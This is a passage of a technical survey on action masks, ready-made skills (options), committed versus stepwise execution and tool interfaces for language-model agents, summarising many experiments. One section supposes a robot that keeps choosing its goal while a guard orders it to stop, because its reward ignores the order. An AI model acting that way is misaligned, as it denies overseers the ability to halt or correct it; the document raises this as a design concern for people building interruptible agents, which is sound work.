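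The proposed remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns to play under the true mask. When its predictions replaced the true mask, the agent scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. With the true mask, it scored 48.8, more than the agent that had never learned to predict validity.

### Masks that encode advice

Masks can also block actions that are possible but seem unwise. Unlike a mask that blocks only illegal moves in a game, such a mask can remove the best action. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, tested masks of this kind on three business problems.

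In a car factory's paint shop, an agent had to reorder cars to minimise colour changes on the painting line. The masks blocked invalid moves and also forced certain good ones, such as sending out a waiting car that matched the current colour. The masks roughly halved the number of colour changes with the largest storage area but made almost no difference with the smallest, where the agent had little room to reorder cars.

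The largest gain came in managing a building's electricity use. The agent could switch off the air conditioning only three times a day and learned at the end of the day whether it had kept peak demand below a limit. Without a mask it never succeeded, even after a million training steps. A mask that allowed switching off only when forecast demand was high raised the success rate to 100% with perfect forecasts and 34% with the least accurate ones. Masks that also allowed switching off at moderate demand left the success rate at zero. An agent that acts at random is likely to use up its three chances early in the day, so it has very few successes to learn from.

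For inventory management, Stappert and colleagues based two masks on a standard rule that tops up stock to a fixed level. The rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, and delivery times were unpredictable, the masks cut total costs by 2% to 5%. When the two cost the same, the rule was a poor guide and the masks raised total costs by 9% to 16%. Whether the masks helped therefore depended on the relative cost of a lost sale, which the designer might not know exactly.

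Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write the masks. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 divide a task into steps and choose which actions to allow in each. An agent approaching a door could only turn and move forward, and once there it could only turn and operate the door. In the hardest task, fetching a key from one of six rooms to unlock a door, agents with masks succeeded at least 80% of the time, against at most 70% for those without. In one version of a task where a gripper moves a block, the masks sometimes lowered the success rate, but the difference was within the variation between the four runs.

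A program called a solver checked the logic that decides when each step is complete. It caught a mistake in ChatGPT-5's first rule, which stopped counting a door as open when the agent stood in the doorway and hid it from view. But the solver didn't check whether the masks blocked a useful action, which is how a mask causes ceiling loss.

Language models can be restricted in this way too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, trained models to play chess with the allowed moves listed in the prompt. If a model didn't find the best move in a batch of attempts, they removed the moves it had tried from the list and asked again. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way solved more chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without this method. The restriction is temporary and is meant to make the model try moves it would otherwise ignore. It is also softer than an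 ordinary mask, because the model can still name a forbidden move, though it is penalized for doing so.

### Masks for continuous control

A robot's motor can take any value within a range, so designers can't block actions by removing them from a list. They can divide the range into steps, but *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) warns that this may rule out the best policy. It proposes masks that keep the controls continuous, for example by cutting off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the allowed region.

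Obstacles make this harder because they can split the safe directions into separate ranges, such as left or right of a pillar. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) compared several methods on this problem. When agents had trained without obstacles, the only method that worked was masking a list of discrete directions. When they had trained with obstacles, the best method depended on the task.

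Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CAMEL*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 to write short control programs for simulated walking robots. The learning agent had to keep each motor command within 0.3 of the program's suggestion, on a scale from −1 to 1. This limit applied less and less often and disappeared after the first fifth of training. The programs were poor controllers. The one for a one-legged hopping robot scored 408, while an expert policy scored about 3,245, but the programs still sped up learning for this robot and for a four-legged one. A two-legged walker, whose program mostly made it stand still or tip over, did not benefit.

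Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the program's suggestions with random ones. Agents whose mask was gradually removed ended up performing similarly to agents trained without one, while agents under a permanent random mask failed to learn. Gradually removing the mask, like adding buttons back, therefore protects the agent from its designer's mistakes.

### What happened to controllability

Most of these studies measured only return, success rates and learning speed, because their purpose was to improve performance. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), for example, describes action masks as a way to increase the reward that algorithms achieve. When Zhang and colleagues call exploration "controllable", they mean that the trainer can steer which moves the model tries. Stappert and colleagues hoped that managers would trust an agent more if it followed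 familiar rules, but they didn't ask any managers whether they would.

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the trade-off. In one of its tasks, an agent fills in a Sudoku grid that it sees only as an image, and learns which moves to mask by being told when a grid breaks the rules. Across four tasks, agents with these masks learned faster and broke the rules much less often during training. Capability and control improved together in this respect, but the violation count measures only how well the agents kept to the rules. A person might still be unable to predict an agent's next move or correct a bad one.

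A mask that follows a fixed rule and works properly guarantees that the agent won't take a particular action in a particular situation. Other restrictions in these studies could make control worse. The Minecraft agent that always attacks, for example, can't refrain from hitting whatever is in front of it. Another risk is that an agent comes to depend on the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is also safe, so their mask would stop an agent from walking into lava. An agent trained this way has no reason to learn to avoid lava itself, so nothing else would stop it if the mask failed.

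Their learned predictor might help here, because people can inspect its judgements about which actions are valid and correct the wrong ones. Zabounidis and colleagues present this as a practical benefit and report that the predictor is 99% accurate. They didn't test people inspecting or correcting it, so we don't know how many of the remaining errors a reviewer would catch, or how quickly.

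## Whether ready-made skills speed learning

Masks and missing buttons change which steps an agent can take, but it still chooses every step itself. An agent with ready-made skills, or options, makes far fewer choices. In theory, options that suit the task can cut the practice an agent needs by a factor of hundreds. Agents with options have often learned faster in experiments too. But researchers investigating why found that some of the improvement came from other techniques used alongside the options, and that agents without options could match much of the rest.

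### Three reasons to expect an improvement

Klissarov and colleagues group the main expected benefits under exploration, credit assignment and transfer. Exploration is the search for useful experience. A robot that picks single steps at random mostly stays near its starting point, because one step often undoes the last. If it instead picks doors at random and walks through them, it soon sees most of the building.

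Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. In the simplest learning algorithms, knowledge of the reward moves back by about one decision per attempt. The first time the robot finds its dock, it learns only that its last step was a good one. On the next attempt, it can learn the same about the step before. If the trip takes 60 steps, the robot may need about 60 attempts to learn anything about its first step, compared with about six attempts if the trip takes six options.

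Transfer is the reuse of a skill in a new task. A robot that learned to open doors in one building doesn't have to learn from scratch in the next. Klissarov and colleagues also expect skills to help agents plan and make agents easier for people to understand.

### Doorways on a grid

Jong and colleagues studied how options affect learning on a grid of 104 squares divided into four rooms. The agent started in the upper-left room and got a reward of 1 for reaching a square near the lower-right corner. One move in five sent the agent sideways. Earlier researchers had used this grid to demonstrate options, and its doorways are obvious places to aim for.

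At the time, programs that discovered options typically did so partway through learning. They identified a promising place, such as a doorway, and used experience replay (learning again from stored records of past moves) to work out how to reach it. Jong and colleagues separated the effect of the options from that of the replay by comparing three agents that learned in the same way for 20 attempts. The first then carried on as before, the second replayed its records to learn four options, one for each doorway, and the third did the same amount of replay without creating any options. Over 50 runs, both agents that used replay did much better than the first, but they improved equally, so the options added no benefit beyond that of replay in this test.

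The researchers then had an agent learn the routes to the doorways at the same time as the overall task. In its early attempts, it took far more steps to reach the goal than an agent without options. An agent given perfect routes at the start also did badly, so poor routes weren't the main cause. Before an agent has found the goal, it chooses at random, and each option it chose took it to a doorway, at least five steps from the goal. If it picks evenly among four single steps and four options, the chance of choosing five single steps in a row is 1 in 32, and those steps would also have to lead in the right direction.

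Limiting when or where the agent could use the options solved this problem. One agent received them only after 20 attempts, when it already knew roughly where the goal was. It had no help before then, but improved rapidly afterward. Another could use them from the start everywhere except the room with the goal, and it also learned faster than the agent without options.

Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it treats every untried action as excellent until it learns otherwise. This draws it away from the doorways but also cancels the benefit of options, because the agent has to try every alternative often enough to learn that it is worse. Jong and colleagues gave one optimistic agent an option that led straight to the goal from anywhere, and it still learned no faster than an agent with only single steps.

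Removing actions avoids this, since an agent doesn't need to test actions it doesn't have. In the last experiment, an agent could only travel between doorways until it reached the final room, where it could only take single steps. It learned very quickly, because it made nearly all its decisions in about a quarter of the squares. Every route to the goal passes through a doorway, so the restriction barely reduced its performance, if at all. But the designer had to know which room contained the goal, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to find out.

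### Four-legged robots

By 2019, experience replay was standard, and hierarchical agents were solving tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and pushing the block to a target in a maze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and results were averaged over five runs.

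In Nachum and colleagues' best hierarchical agent, a higher-level policy set a new target position every ten steps, and a lower-level policy moved the robot's joints to reach it. The ten-step interval determined both how long the robot pursued each target while gathering experience and how many steps counted as one decision when the higher-level policy learned from that experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. For learning, any interval longer than one step was enough, and it made a large difference in only two of the four tasks. For gathering experience, pursuing each target for longer tended to help in three. But even a robot that set a new target at every step usually made some progress, so decision length couldn't explain all of the hierarchical agents' advantage over flat ones.

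They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It controlled the joints directly and took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. It did best when it learned from the reward over three steps at a time instead of one, matching the hierarchical agent on three tasks and doing slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent that learned from several steps at a time but had only its own experience made no progress. The flat agents' main problem was therefore the experience they collected, which points to exploration as the main benefit of hierarchy.

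If that is right, flat agents should succeed once they explore better. Nachum and colleagues tried two simple methods:

- Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy to collect reward and another to reach random positions. At regular intervals, the agent picks one of them at random to control the robot, choosing the reward-seeking policy 80% of the time.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies to collect reward and picks one at random at each interval.

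Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when the robot had to push the obstacle aside. Both nearly always worked better if the chosen policy stayed in control for more than one step. So sticking with one behaviour for a while is useful, but an agent can do that in training without a hierarchy. The designer can therefore get much of the faster learning without restricting the finished agent's actions.

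### What exploration doesn't explain

Nachum and colleagues trained their agents on one task at a time, so they couldn't measure the benefit of reusing skills. Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on several related tasks at once, such as reaching for blocks and stacking them. They compared three policies: a flat one, one that could choose among several sub-policies at every step, and one that could also stay with a sub-policy for a while. Sub-policies helped on all but the simplest tasks, and being able to stay with one helped further, especially with stacking.

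Wulfmeier and colleagues also forced some agents to switch between sub-policies less often. This made little difference when the agents learned the sub-policies from scratch, but it considerably improved performance when they started a harder task with sub-policies learned on easier ones. The researchers suggest that finding sub-policies that both solve a task and stay useful for long stretches can take more data than just solving the task.

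There is also evidence that hierarchy helps with credit assignment. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that some comparison agents had a high success rate at the start of training but completely failed to build on it, so better exploration wasn't enough. The paper concludes that suitable multi-step behaviours help an agent learn from its successes as well as find them.

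### Longer options, worse results

Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*, tested whether committing to a behaviour for longer helps more. Their agent, H2O2, learns options from its own experience and also keeps its primitive actions. On eight difficult first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds, it performed about as well as a strong flat agent and was slightly ahead more often than behind. H2O2 had a clear advantage on two tasks, but it also had a larger neural network, and a flat agent with a larger network overtook it on one of those two tasks.

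An option in H2O2 ends when the agent reaches the option's goal or a time limit runs out. A limit of 7 steps worked best. With a limit of 16, the agent spent about as much time on multi-step behaviour but collected less reward. A limit of 32 gave the worst results, and the agent ended up using multi-step behaviour less. For about half of the first two billion frames of training, it kept choosing invalid goals and wasted the steps. Avila Pires and colleagues suspect that this kept it from gathering the experience it needed to learn good options. Longer options made the best available result harder to learn, but they can't have lowered it, because H2O2 could always fall back on primitive actions.

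Giving the agent a wider choice of options didn't reliably help either. H2O2 describes each goal with a list of numbers, and lists of 32 worked better than lists of 16 or 48. The version with the least varied goals performed best. Making the agent give less weight to distant rewards encouraged it to use options, because an option can reach a later reward in fewer decisions, but the agent's return fell. How much an agent uses its options is therefore a poor measure of whether they help.

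But options do more than make the agent repeat one action, since an option can have the agent turn and then walk forward. When Avila Pires and colleagues made flat agents repeat each action for two or three times as long as usual, the agents lost fine control and their performance dropped sharply.

### Giving up performance to learn sooner

Klissarov and colleagues say that an agent using ready-made skills usually gives up some performance in exchange for sample efficiency, which means reaching a good result with less experience. One of their examples is the door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door. They compare this trade-off to programming. A programmer with unlimited time and only one task might write in assembly language, which gives precise control of the machine, but most programmers accept somewhat slower programs to finish them sooner.

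The agent accepts a ceiling loss to reduce its learning loss, but neither the loss nor the reduction is certain. One of Jong and colleagues' agents gave up most of its single steps with little or no loss, while another, which had options everywhere, kept all its single steps and learned more slowly. Unsuitable options can also harm both learning speed and the final result.

Finding options also takes experience and computation. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a task's structure can take more of both than solving the task with a flat agent. Using options makes more sense if the agent will reuse them in many tasks, or if someone can supply them from existing knowledge.

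*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to help divide a task into skills and reward progress on them. In a small grid game where the agent needs a key to open a door, agents trained this way learned much faster at first than agents that learned only from the game's own reward. The agents without the added rewards eventually caught up, and in some cases finished about 5% ahead.

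### Skills proposed by a language model

The advantage can be much larger when a task requires many steps in the right order. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the manual for Craftax, the survival game used to test action masks, and proposed skills such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. It also specified what the agent needed before using each skill and what the skill should achieve. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy for each skill.

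After a billion frames in the simpler version of the game, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts, against 46.9% for the best of six flat agents. In the full game, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of attempts, and the flat agents never did. Some of this difference may come from the rewards, because the flat agents were rewarded for every achievement in the game, including those irrelevant to diamonds, while SCALAR practised only the skills its target required.

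That focus was a disadvantage on the easier task of entering the dungeon. SCALAR succeeded 58% of the time, or 85% with a different type of network, while the flat agents' rates ranged from 77% to 97%. An agent can enter the dungeon without fighting the monsters outside, so SCALAR had skipped those fights. The flat agents had fought them for the rewards and were better prepared to survive inside.

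The language model's instructions also contained mistakes. They required 19 pieces of wood before the search for diamonds, when 9 were enough. SCALAR normally has the language model compare its instructions with successful attempts and correct them. Without this step, the rate of diamond collection fell to 67%. When the researchers raised the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to three, SCALAR's success rate with uncorrected instructions fell to 0.7%, while a flat agent's fell only from 34.8% to 32.8%. With corrections, SCALAR's rate recovered to 86.7%. Ready-made skills can thus make an agent more fragile when its environment changes, unless someone or something updates them.

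### Skills for language-model agents

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model that chose among existing skills matched hand-written decision rules and clearly beat a flat agent. The test covered only one game and one model, but it suggests that the skills mattered more than whether a model or rules chose among them.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels and a single mistake can be fatal. The researchers wrote 78 skills in ordinary computer code, including exploring, opening doors and fighting. They compared language models that could use only primitive actions, only skills, or both.

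Fourteen models first played without further training. With only skills, they progressed nearly three times as far through the game on average as with primitive actions, and an average game cost $0.59 instead of $4.35 because they made fewer decisions. When they had both skills and primitive actions, they kept most of that progress, but the average cost rose to $1.36.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average deepest dungeon level they reached before and after training:

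| Available actions | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen-3.5-4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions only | 1.08, 1.46 | 1.17, 1.54 |
| Skills and primitive actions | 1.48, 4.80 | 1.81, 4.97 |
| Skills only | 2.48, 4.85 | 2.45, 5.51 |

Averaged over the two models, the gain was 7.2 times as large with skills alone as with primitive actions alone, and 8.6 times as large with both. The models with both started lower and finished slightly behind those with skills alone. But their maximum possible performance is higher, so they might overtake the skills-only models with more training.

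These ratios overstate how much less experience the models with skills needed. The researchers gave every model the same number of decisions, but one skill can take many steps in the game, so the models with skills played more steps. They also improved faster per hour of training. The comparison is therefore useful to a developer whose main expense is running the language model, but less useful to one whose robot wears out with every step.

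On new tasks, training helped the Llama model more when it used primitive actions than when it used skills. After training in NetHack, the model tried seven smaller tasks built on the same game. Its success rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8% with skills, and from 12.2% to 24.8% with primitive actions. It still did much better with skills, but the gap shrank from about 44 percentage points to 37.

Cupiał and colleagues tested how an incomplete list of skills affects an untrained model by removing one group of skills at a time. Without the exploration skills, which included using stairs, the model that had only skills could hardly advance. Models that also had primitive actions generally lost less performance, although they too did worst without the exploration skills.

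One game shows how primitive actions can help. GPT-5 had entered a vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and none of the 78 skills could do that. It also had primitive actions, so it dropped all 650 pieces, walked out along the corridor and went back to using skills. It found this solution slowly, after opening and cancelling unrelated menus, trying the exploration skill without effect, and walking north and back.

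## Finishing a multi-step action or interrupting it

An agent can have every skill it needs and still do badly if it has to finish one before starting another. Suppose the robot has chosen the option "go to the east door", and someone locks that door when the robot is halfway there. The option's policy can correct for slipping wheels but can't change the destination. Unless the designer wrote a termination condition that covers locked doors, the robot has to reach the door before it can choose another option.

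### Switching when another choice looks better

Sutton and colleagues proposed that the agent compare two values at every step. $Q(s,o)$ is the return it can expect from state $s$ if it finishes option $o$ and then carries on as usual. $V(s)$ is the return it can expect if it chooses again now. The agent may drop the option whenever $Q(s,o) < V(s)$. With the east door locked, finishing might be worth 0.3 and choosing again 0.5, so the robot turns round at once.

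They proved that an agent that switches in this way does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes, and strictly better from any state that might lead to a switch. To see why, imagine a robot that may switch only during its current option and must finish every later one. Switching raises its expected return, and if it never switches, it behaves just like a robot that always finishes. The same reasoning then applies to allowing a switch during the next option, and so on for the whole journey.

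The proof works for any set of options, and the agent doesn't have to take every opportunity to switch. But the values must be correct for the policy the agent follows, and the environment's rules must stay fixed. A learning agent has only estimates, so it might drop a good option because it overrates another. The calculation also leaves out any reward lost by switching. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise average reward per step.

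In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. It takes 600 steps if it must reach each landmark on its route, but 474 if it may switch options before reaching one, because it can cut corners. The best route with primitive actions takes 425. Having to finish options therefore accounted for at least 126 of the 175 extra steps, even though nothing unexpected happened on the way. In another example, the options bring a moving weight to rest at position 1 or position 2. An agent that finishes each option stops the weight at position 1 before moving it on, and takes over 200 steps to get it to position 2. An agent that may switch early takes 121.

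### How a policy is run and what it was trained for

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compares two ways of running an agent that has options. In semi-Markov (committed) execution, the agent runs every option to its end. In Markov (stepwise) execution, the agent chooses again at every step and may choose the same option.

Requiring an agent to finish every multi-step action, or option, that it starts can reduce its return in two ways. Execution loss is the return lost by running a policy this way instead of letting the same policy choose again at each step. Policy loss arises in training, because an agent that has to finish every option learns to avoid routes that pay off only if it can switch partway through.

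Liu and Jing illustrate both losses with a corridor that runs around a solid block. The agent, a robot, starts on the bottom side, four squares from the left corner and one from the right. It must reach the top left corner, which is 12 steps away by the left side and 14 by the right. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each of the robot's options is to walk to a square exactly five steps away. Each time the robot enters the bottom left corner, it has a 50% chance of moving two squares up without penalty. Each time it enters the bottom right corner, it has a 50% chance of moving all the way to the top right corner, also without penalty.

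A robot trained for committed execution goes left. Its first destination is the square just above the corner. If the corner carries it two squares up, it overshoots by one and has to walk back, so the trip takes 12 steps whether or not it jumps. If the robot runs the same policy stepwise, it picks a new destination after the jump and saves two steps. Half of its trips then take 10 steps and half take 12, an average of 11.

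A robot trained for stepwise execution goes right. It enters the corner after one step, and if it is carried to the top, it has five steps left. Otherwise it steps out of the corner and back in to try again, which takes two steps. It fails once on average, so the average trip takes $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$ steps. If the robot has to finish each multi-step action, the same policy is the worst of all. Its first destination is four squares above the corner, so even when the robot is carried to the top, it has to walk back down, and every trip takes 14 steps.

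| | Run committed | Run stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for committed execution | −12 | −11 |
| Trained for stepwise execution | −14 | −8 |

The difference between the best result and the ordinary committed robot is

$$-8 - (-12) = \underbrace{[-8 - (-11)]}_{\text{policy loss: } 3} + \underbrace{[-11 - (-12)]}_{\text{execution loss: } 1}$$

Changing how the trained robot runs therefore recovers only a quarter of the loss, and recovering the rest requires retraining. Making the robot finish its options adds four steps if it trained under that rule, but six if the designer imposes the rule after training.

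### When choosing again does harm

Liu and Jing prove that, for a two-level agent like this one, stepwise execution is at least as good as committed execution if the higher-level policy is optimal for the way it originally ran and the options stay the same. The general proof also assumes bounded rewards and a minimum chance that the task ends at each step, but they calculated the corridor's returns directly.

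With more levels, Liu and Jing add the compatibility condition that everything a lower level can choose must also be available to the top level. Suppose the top level of a delivery robot chooses a floor, the middle level chooses errands on that floor, and the top level's reward comes from deliveries. The middle level has learned to keep the battery full. The robot is carrying a parcel to room 12 when it passes a charger. If it is committed to the errand, it delivers the parcel, but if every level chooses again, the middle level sends it to charge. The top level can't prevent this, because "carry the parcel to room 12" isn't one of its choices. They give a counterexample showing that choosing again from above can lower the return when the condition fails.

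They also tested agents that had trained for a limited time and whose policies were therefore not optimal. One set of tests used a four-room grid in which a third of the agent's attempted moves triggered a random event. The event was either a slip, which sent the agent to a neighbouring square, or a teleport to any free square. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal:

| Random event | Options | Trained and run committed | Trained committed, run stepwise | Trained for and run stepwise |
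|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The averages followed this order in all twelve settings tested, although in some the gaps were small compared with the variation between policies.

Results for simulated robots were more mixed. In one task, a four-legged robot walks to a target. Stepwise execution raised the success rate in a randomised version of this task from 49.1% to 72.1% without retraining, but added only two or three percentage points in three other tasks, including the standard version. Liu and Jing instead changed the last quarter of training for a running robot. The average return rose by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, well within the variation between runs. Committing to an option until it finishes seems to reduce performance most where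 chance often changes which option is best.

### Why training keeps commitment

Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse in the grid. Liu and Jing give two reasons. An agent explores better when it stays with one behaviour for a while. It also learns about an option from what happens between the option's start and its end. If "go to the door" gives way to another option after a single step, the rest of the record describes the other option, and the agent can't easily tell where the first would have led. Both reasons apply only during training, so Liu and Jing let the deployed agent choose again at every step.

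Their most successful method collects experience with committed execution but learns the values for stepwise execution. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent moves its estimate of $Q(s,o)$ towards one of these targets:

$$\text{committed: } r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\right]$$

$$\text{stepwise: } r + \gamma \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that option $o$ ends in $s'$. The committed target uses the value of the best available option only if the current one ends, while the stepwise target always uses it. The drawback is that the agent learns the value of one way of behaving from records of another, which can make its estimates less reliable.

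### Options that disappear

The agents in the grid learned their options with option-critic. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced this method, which is designed to learn each option's policy and termination condition from the task's reward alone, without a designer choosing subgoals. In that paper's four-room experiments, the learned options tended to end near doorways, where a person might also have chosen to end them.

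Option-critic makes the same comparison as Sutton and colleagues, but uses the result to change the option permanently. Where choosing again has a higher value than continuing, the option becomes more likely to end the next time. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) found that in Atari games the chance of ending rose quickly to 100%, so each option lasted a single step, which researchers call option collapse. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes this collapse to primitive actions being enough for an optimal policy, which leaves an agent that maximises return with no lasting reason to keep its options.

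*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) shows that training pushes every inferior option to end sooner but never pushes even the best one to last longer. This is because an option's value, $Q(s,o)$, can equal but never exceed $V(s)$, the value of the best available option.

Options can also fail in the opposite way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that select one option and keep it for the whole task. That option is then an ordinary policy, and the higher level makes no further decisions.

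Collapse doesn't necessarily lower the return. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing forced options to last one step and found that agents still benefited from having more of them. Going from one option to eight cut the average trip from 963 steps to 122, almost the same as for agents that learned when to end their options. The extra options acted as spares. In one version of the grid, each option had settled on a bad action in about 60% of states, but all eight had done so in the same state only 4% of the time.

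Collapse removes a description of the agent's behaviour that people could use. Stepwise execution alone doesn't remove it, because a robot that chooses again at every step may still be running "go to the door", with the door as its destination. After collapse, the option no longer has a destination. Training for reward can cause collapse without anyone deciding on it or noticing.

### Charging the agent for switching

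To keep options from collapsing, Harb and colleagues charge the agent a deliberation cost, $\eta$, each time it ends an option. The idea is that choosing takes computation, while following an option that is already running takes little. Training then makes an option more likely to end only if

$$Q(s,o) - V(s) + \eta < 0$$

so choosing again must be better by more than $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.02, an agent whose options last ten steps pays about 0.002 per step, and one whose options last a single step pays 0.02.

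According to the survey, this can speed up learning but leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. In Harb and colleagues' experiments, a moderate penalty raised the final score. In the simpler of their two versions, a penalty of 0.02 raised it from 512 to 880 in Amidar, a maze-like game, and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. At 0.03, scores were lower than at 0.02 in all four games. The penalty also led the agent in Amidar to keep each option for long stretches and end it mainly at junctions.

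The agent can't simply learn the right charge by maximising its return, because the return is highest when the charge is zero. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, prove this and instead train the charge to match the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative. The charge falls to zero when another option is at least as good. They compared it with other rules in a four-room grid:

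| Rule for switching | Average length of an option | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Charge based on how long the option has lasted | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Charge based on the gap in value | 3.0 | 19.1 |

In a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, researchers moved the goal partway through training. Over the next ten attempts, agents with the value-based penalty succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a fixed penalty, although results varied widely between runs. Adapting the penalty improved performance, but an observer would learn little about where the agent is going from options that last three steps. The option length that gives the best return may be too short to make the agent easy to follow.

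### Reconsidering is different from being stopped

Harb and colleagues argue that longer options make an agent easier to interpret and communicate with. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow a robot's plan in steps such as "reach the stairs" and correct it at that level. Both expectations are plausible, but the experiments above measured steps, scores and success rates, not how well a person could predict or correct the agents.

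The corridor does show how commitment might help an observer. The committed robot, with a return of −12, always arrives after 12 steps. The robot with a return of −8 arrives after 6 steps half the time and after 8 steps a quarter of the time, but occasionally takes much longer. It may also step in and out of the corner several times, which an observer could mistake for a fault. It is faster on average but harder to predict, so here there is a trade-off between capability and controllability.

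Choosing again at every step doesn't make the robot easier for a person to stop. The robot compares estimates of its own reward, and when it breaks off an option, control passes to its own higher-level policy. A guard's order to stop doesn't affect the comparison unless the designer has built it in. If the robot values reaching the east door above every alternative, it will choose the door again at each step, even if the guard keeps telling it to stop.

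The interruption theorem doesn't cover the guard's order either. It applies when the robot switches to something it values more. A person most needs to intervene when the robot wrongly values continuing more, for example because its reward doesn't account for a child standing in the doorway. Stopping then lowers the return as the robot measures it.

A robot that normally finishes its options can still be easy to stop if a separate switch can cut the power to its wheels during any option. The designer has to decide separately how often the robot reconsiders and whether an outside order can interrupt an option. An immediate halt is right when someone is in the way, but if the robot is halfway down a flight of stairs, it would be safer to let it reach the landing first.

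## Fixed tool lists and open command lines for language-model agents

A call to a software tool resembles an option that always runs to its end. The agent chooses a function and its inputs, then cannot choose again until the function finishes. Language-model agents can make such calls in several ways, which differ in what actions are possible and how much the agent can do in one step.

Suppose an accounting agent has to find out which of a company's 40 invoices are overdue. With a typed tool catalogue, it calls one function to list the invoices and then another once for each invoice to open it, reading each result before it makes the next call. With a shell, it can write a short script that opens all 40 invoices, compares the dates and prints only the overdue ones.

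Programmatic tool calling combines features of both. The model writes a program that can contain loops and conditions but can act only by calling functions in the catalogue. The program could check all 40 invoices in one step, but it couldn't read a scanned invoice unless the catalogue had a function for that.

| Way of acting | Limited to listed functions | Can chain and repeat operations in one step |
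|---|---|---|
| Typed tool catalogue | Yes | No |
| Programmatic tool calling | Yes | Yes |
| Shell | No | Yes |

Calling tools one at a time doesn't put any result out of reach if the agent has unlimited steps, but it is expensive. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, point out that the model receives the task and the whole history again at every step. They count this text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the task description has $q$ tokens and each of $T$ steps adds $a$ more, the model reads

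$$Tq + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a description of 2,000 tokens and 80 steps that add 500 tokens each, that comes to 1.74 million. If the agent does the same work in 40 steps that add 1,000 tokens each, it comes to 860,000. Halving the number of steps halves the cost, even though the agent has written and received just as much.

### Simplified commands in 2024

Early language-model agents did badly with an ordinary shell. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that they struggled to edit a few lines of a file and got no warning when an edit broke the program. The paper's system added a small set of simpler commands. A search command returned at most 50 results, a file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and an edit command replaced a range of lines. If an edit contained certain errors, the system discarded it and prompted the model to try again.

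With the new commands, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, fixed 18.0% of 300 real bugs in Python software, compared with 11.0% when it had only a shell. Both agents had first seen a worked example. Without the example, they fixed 16.3% and 7.3%.

Not every simplification helped. One version of the search tool showed results one by one, as many text editors do, and the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. It fixed 12.0% of the bugs with this version, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. Removing the edit command cut the rate to 10.3%.

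SWE-agent added commands that made common operations easier, but its agent could still use the ordinary shell commands. It is therefore weaker evidence for restricting agents than is sometimes assumed. The benefit of the new commands also depended on the models of the time. Developers have since trained leading models to use a shell, and in 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell.

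### Five interfaces for office work

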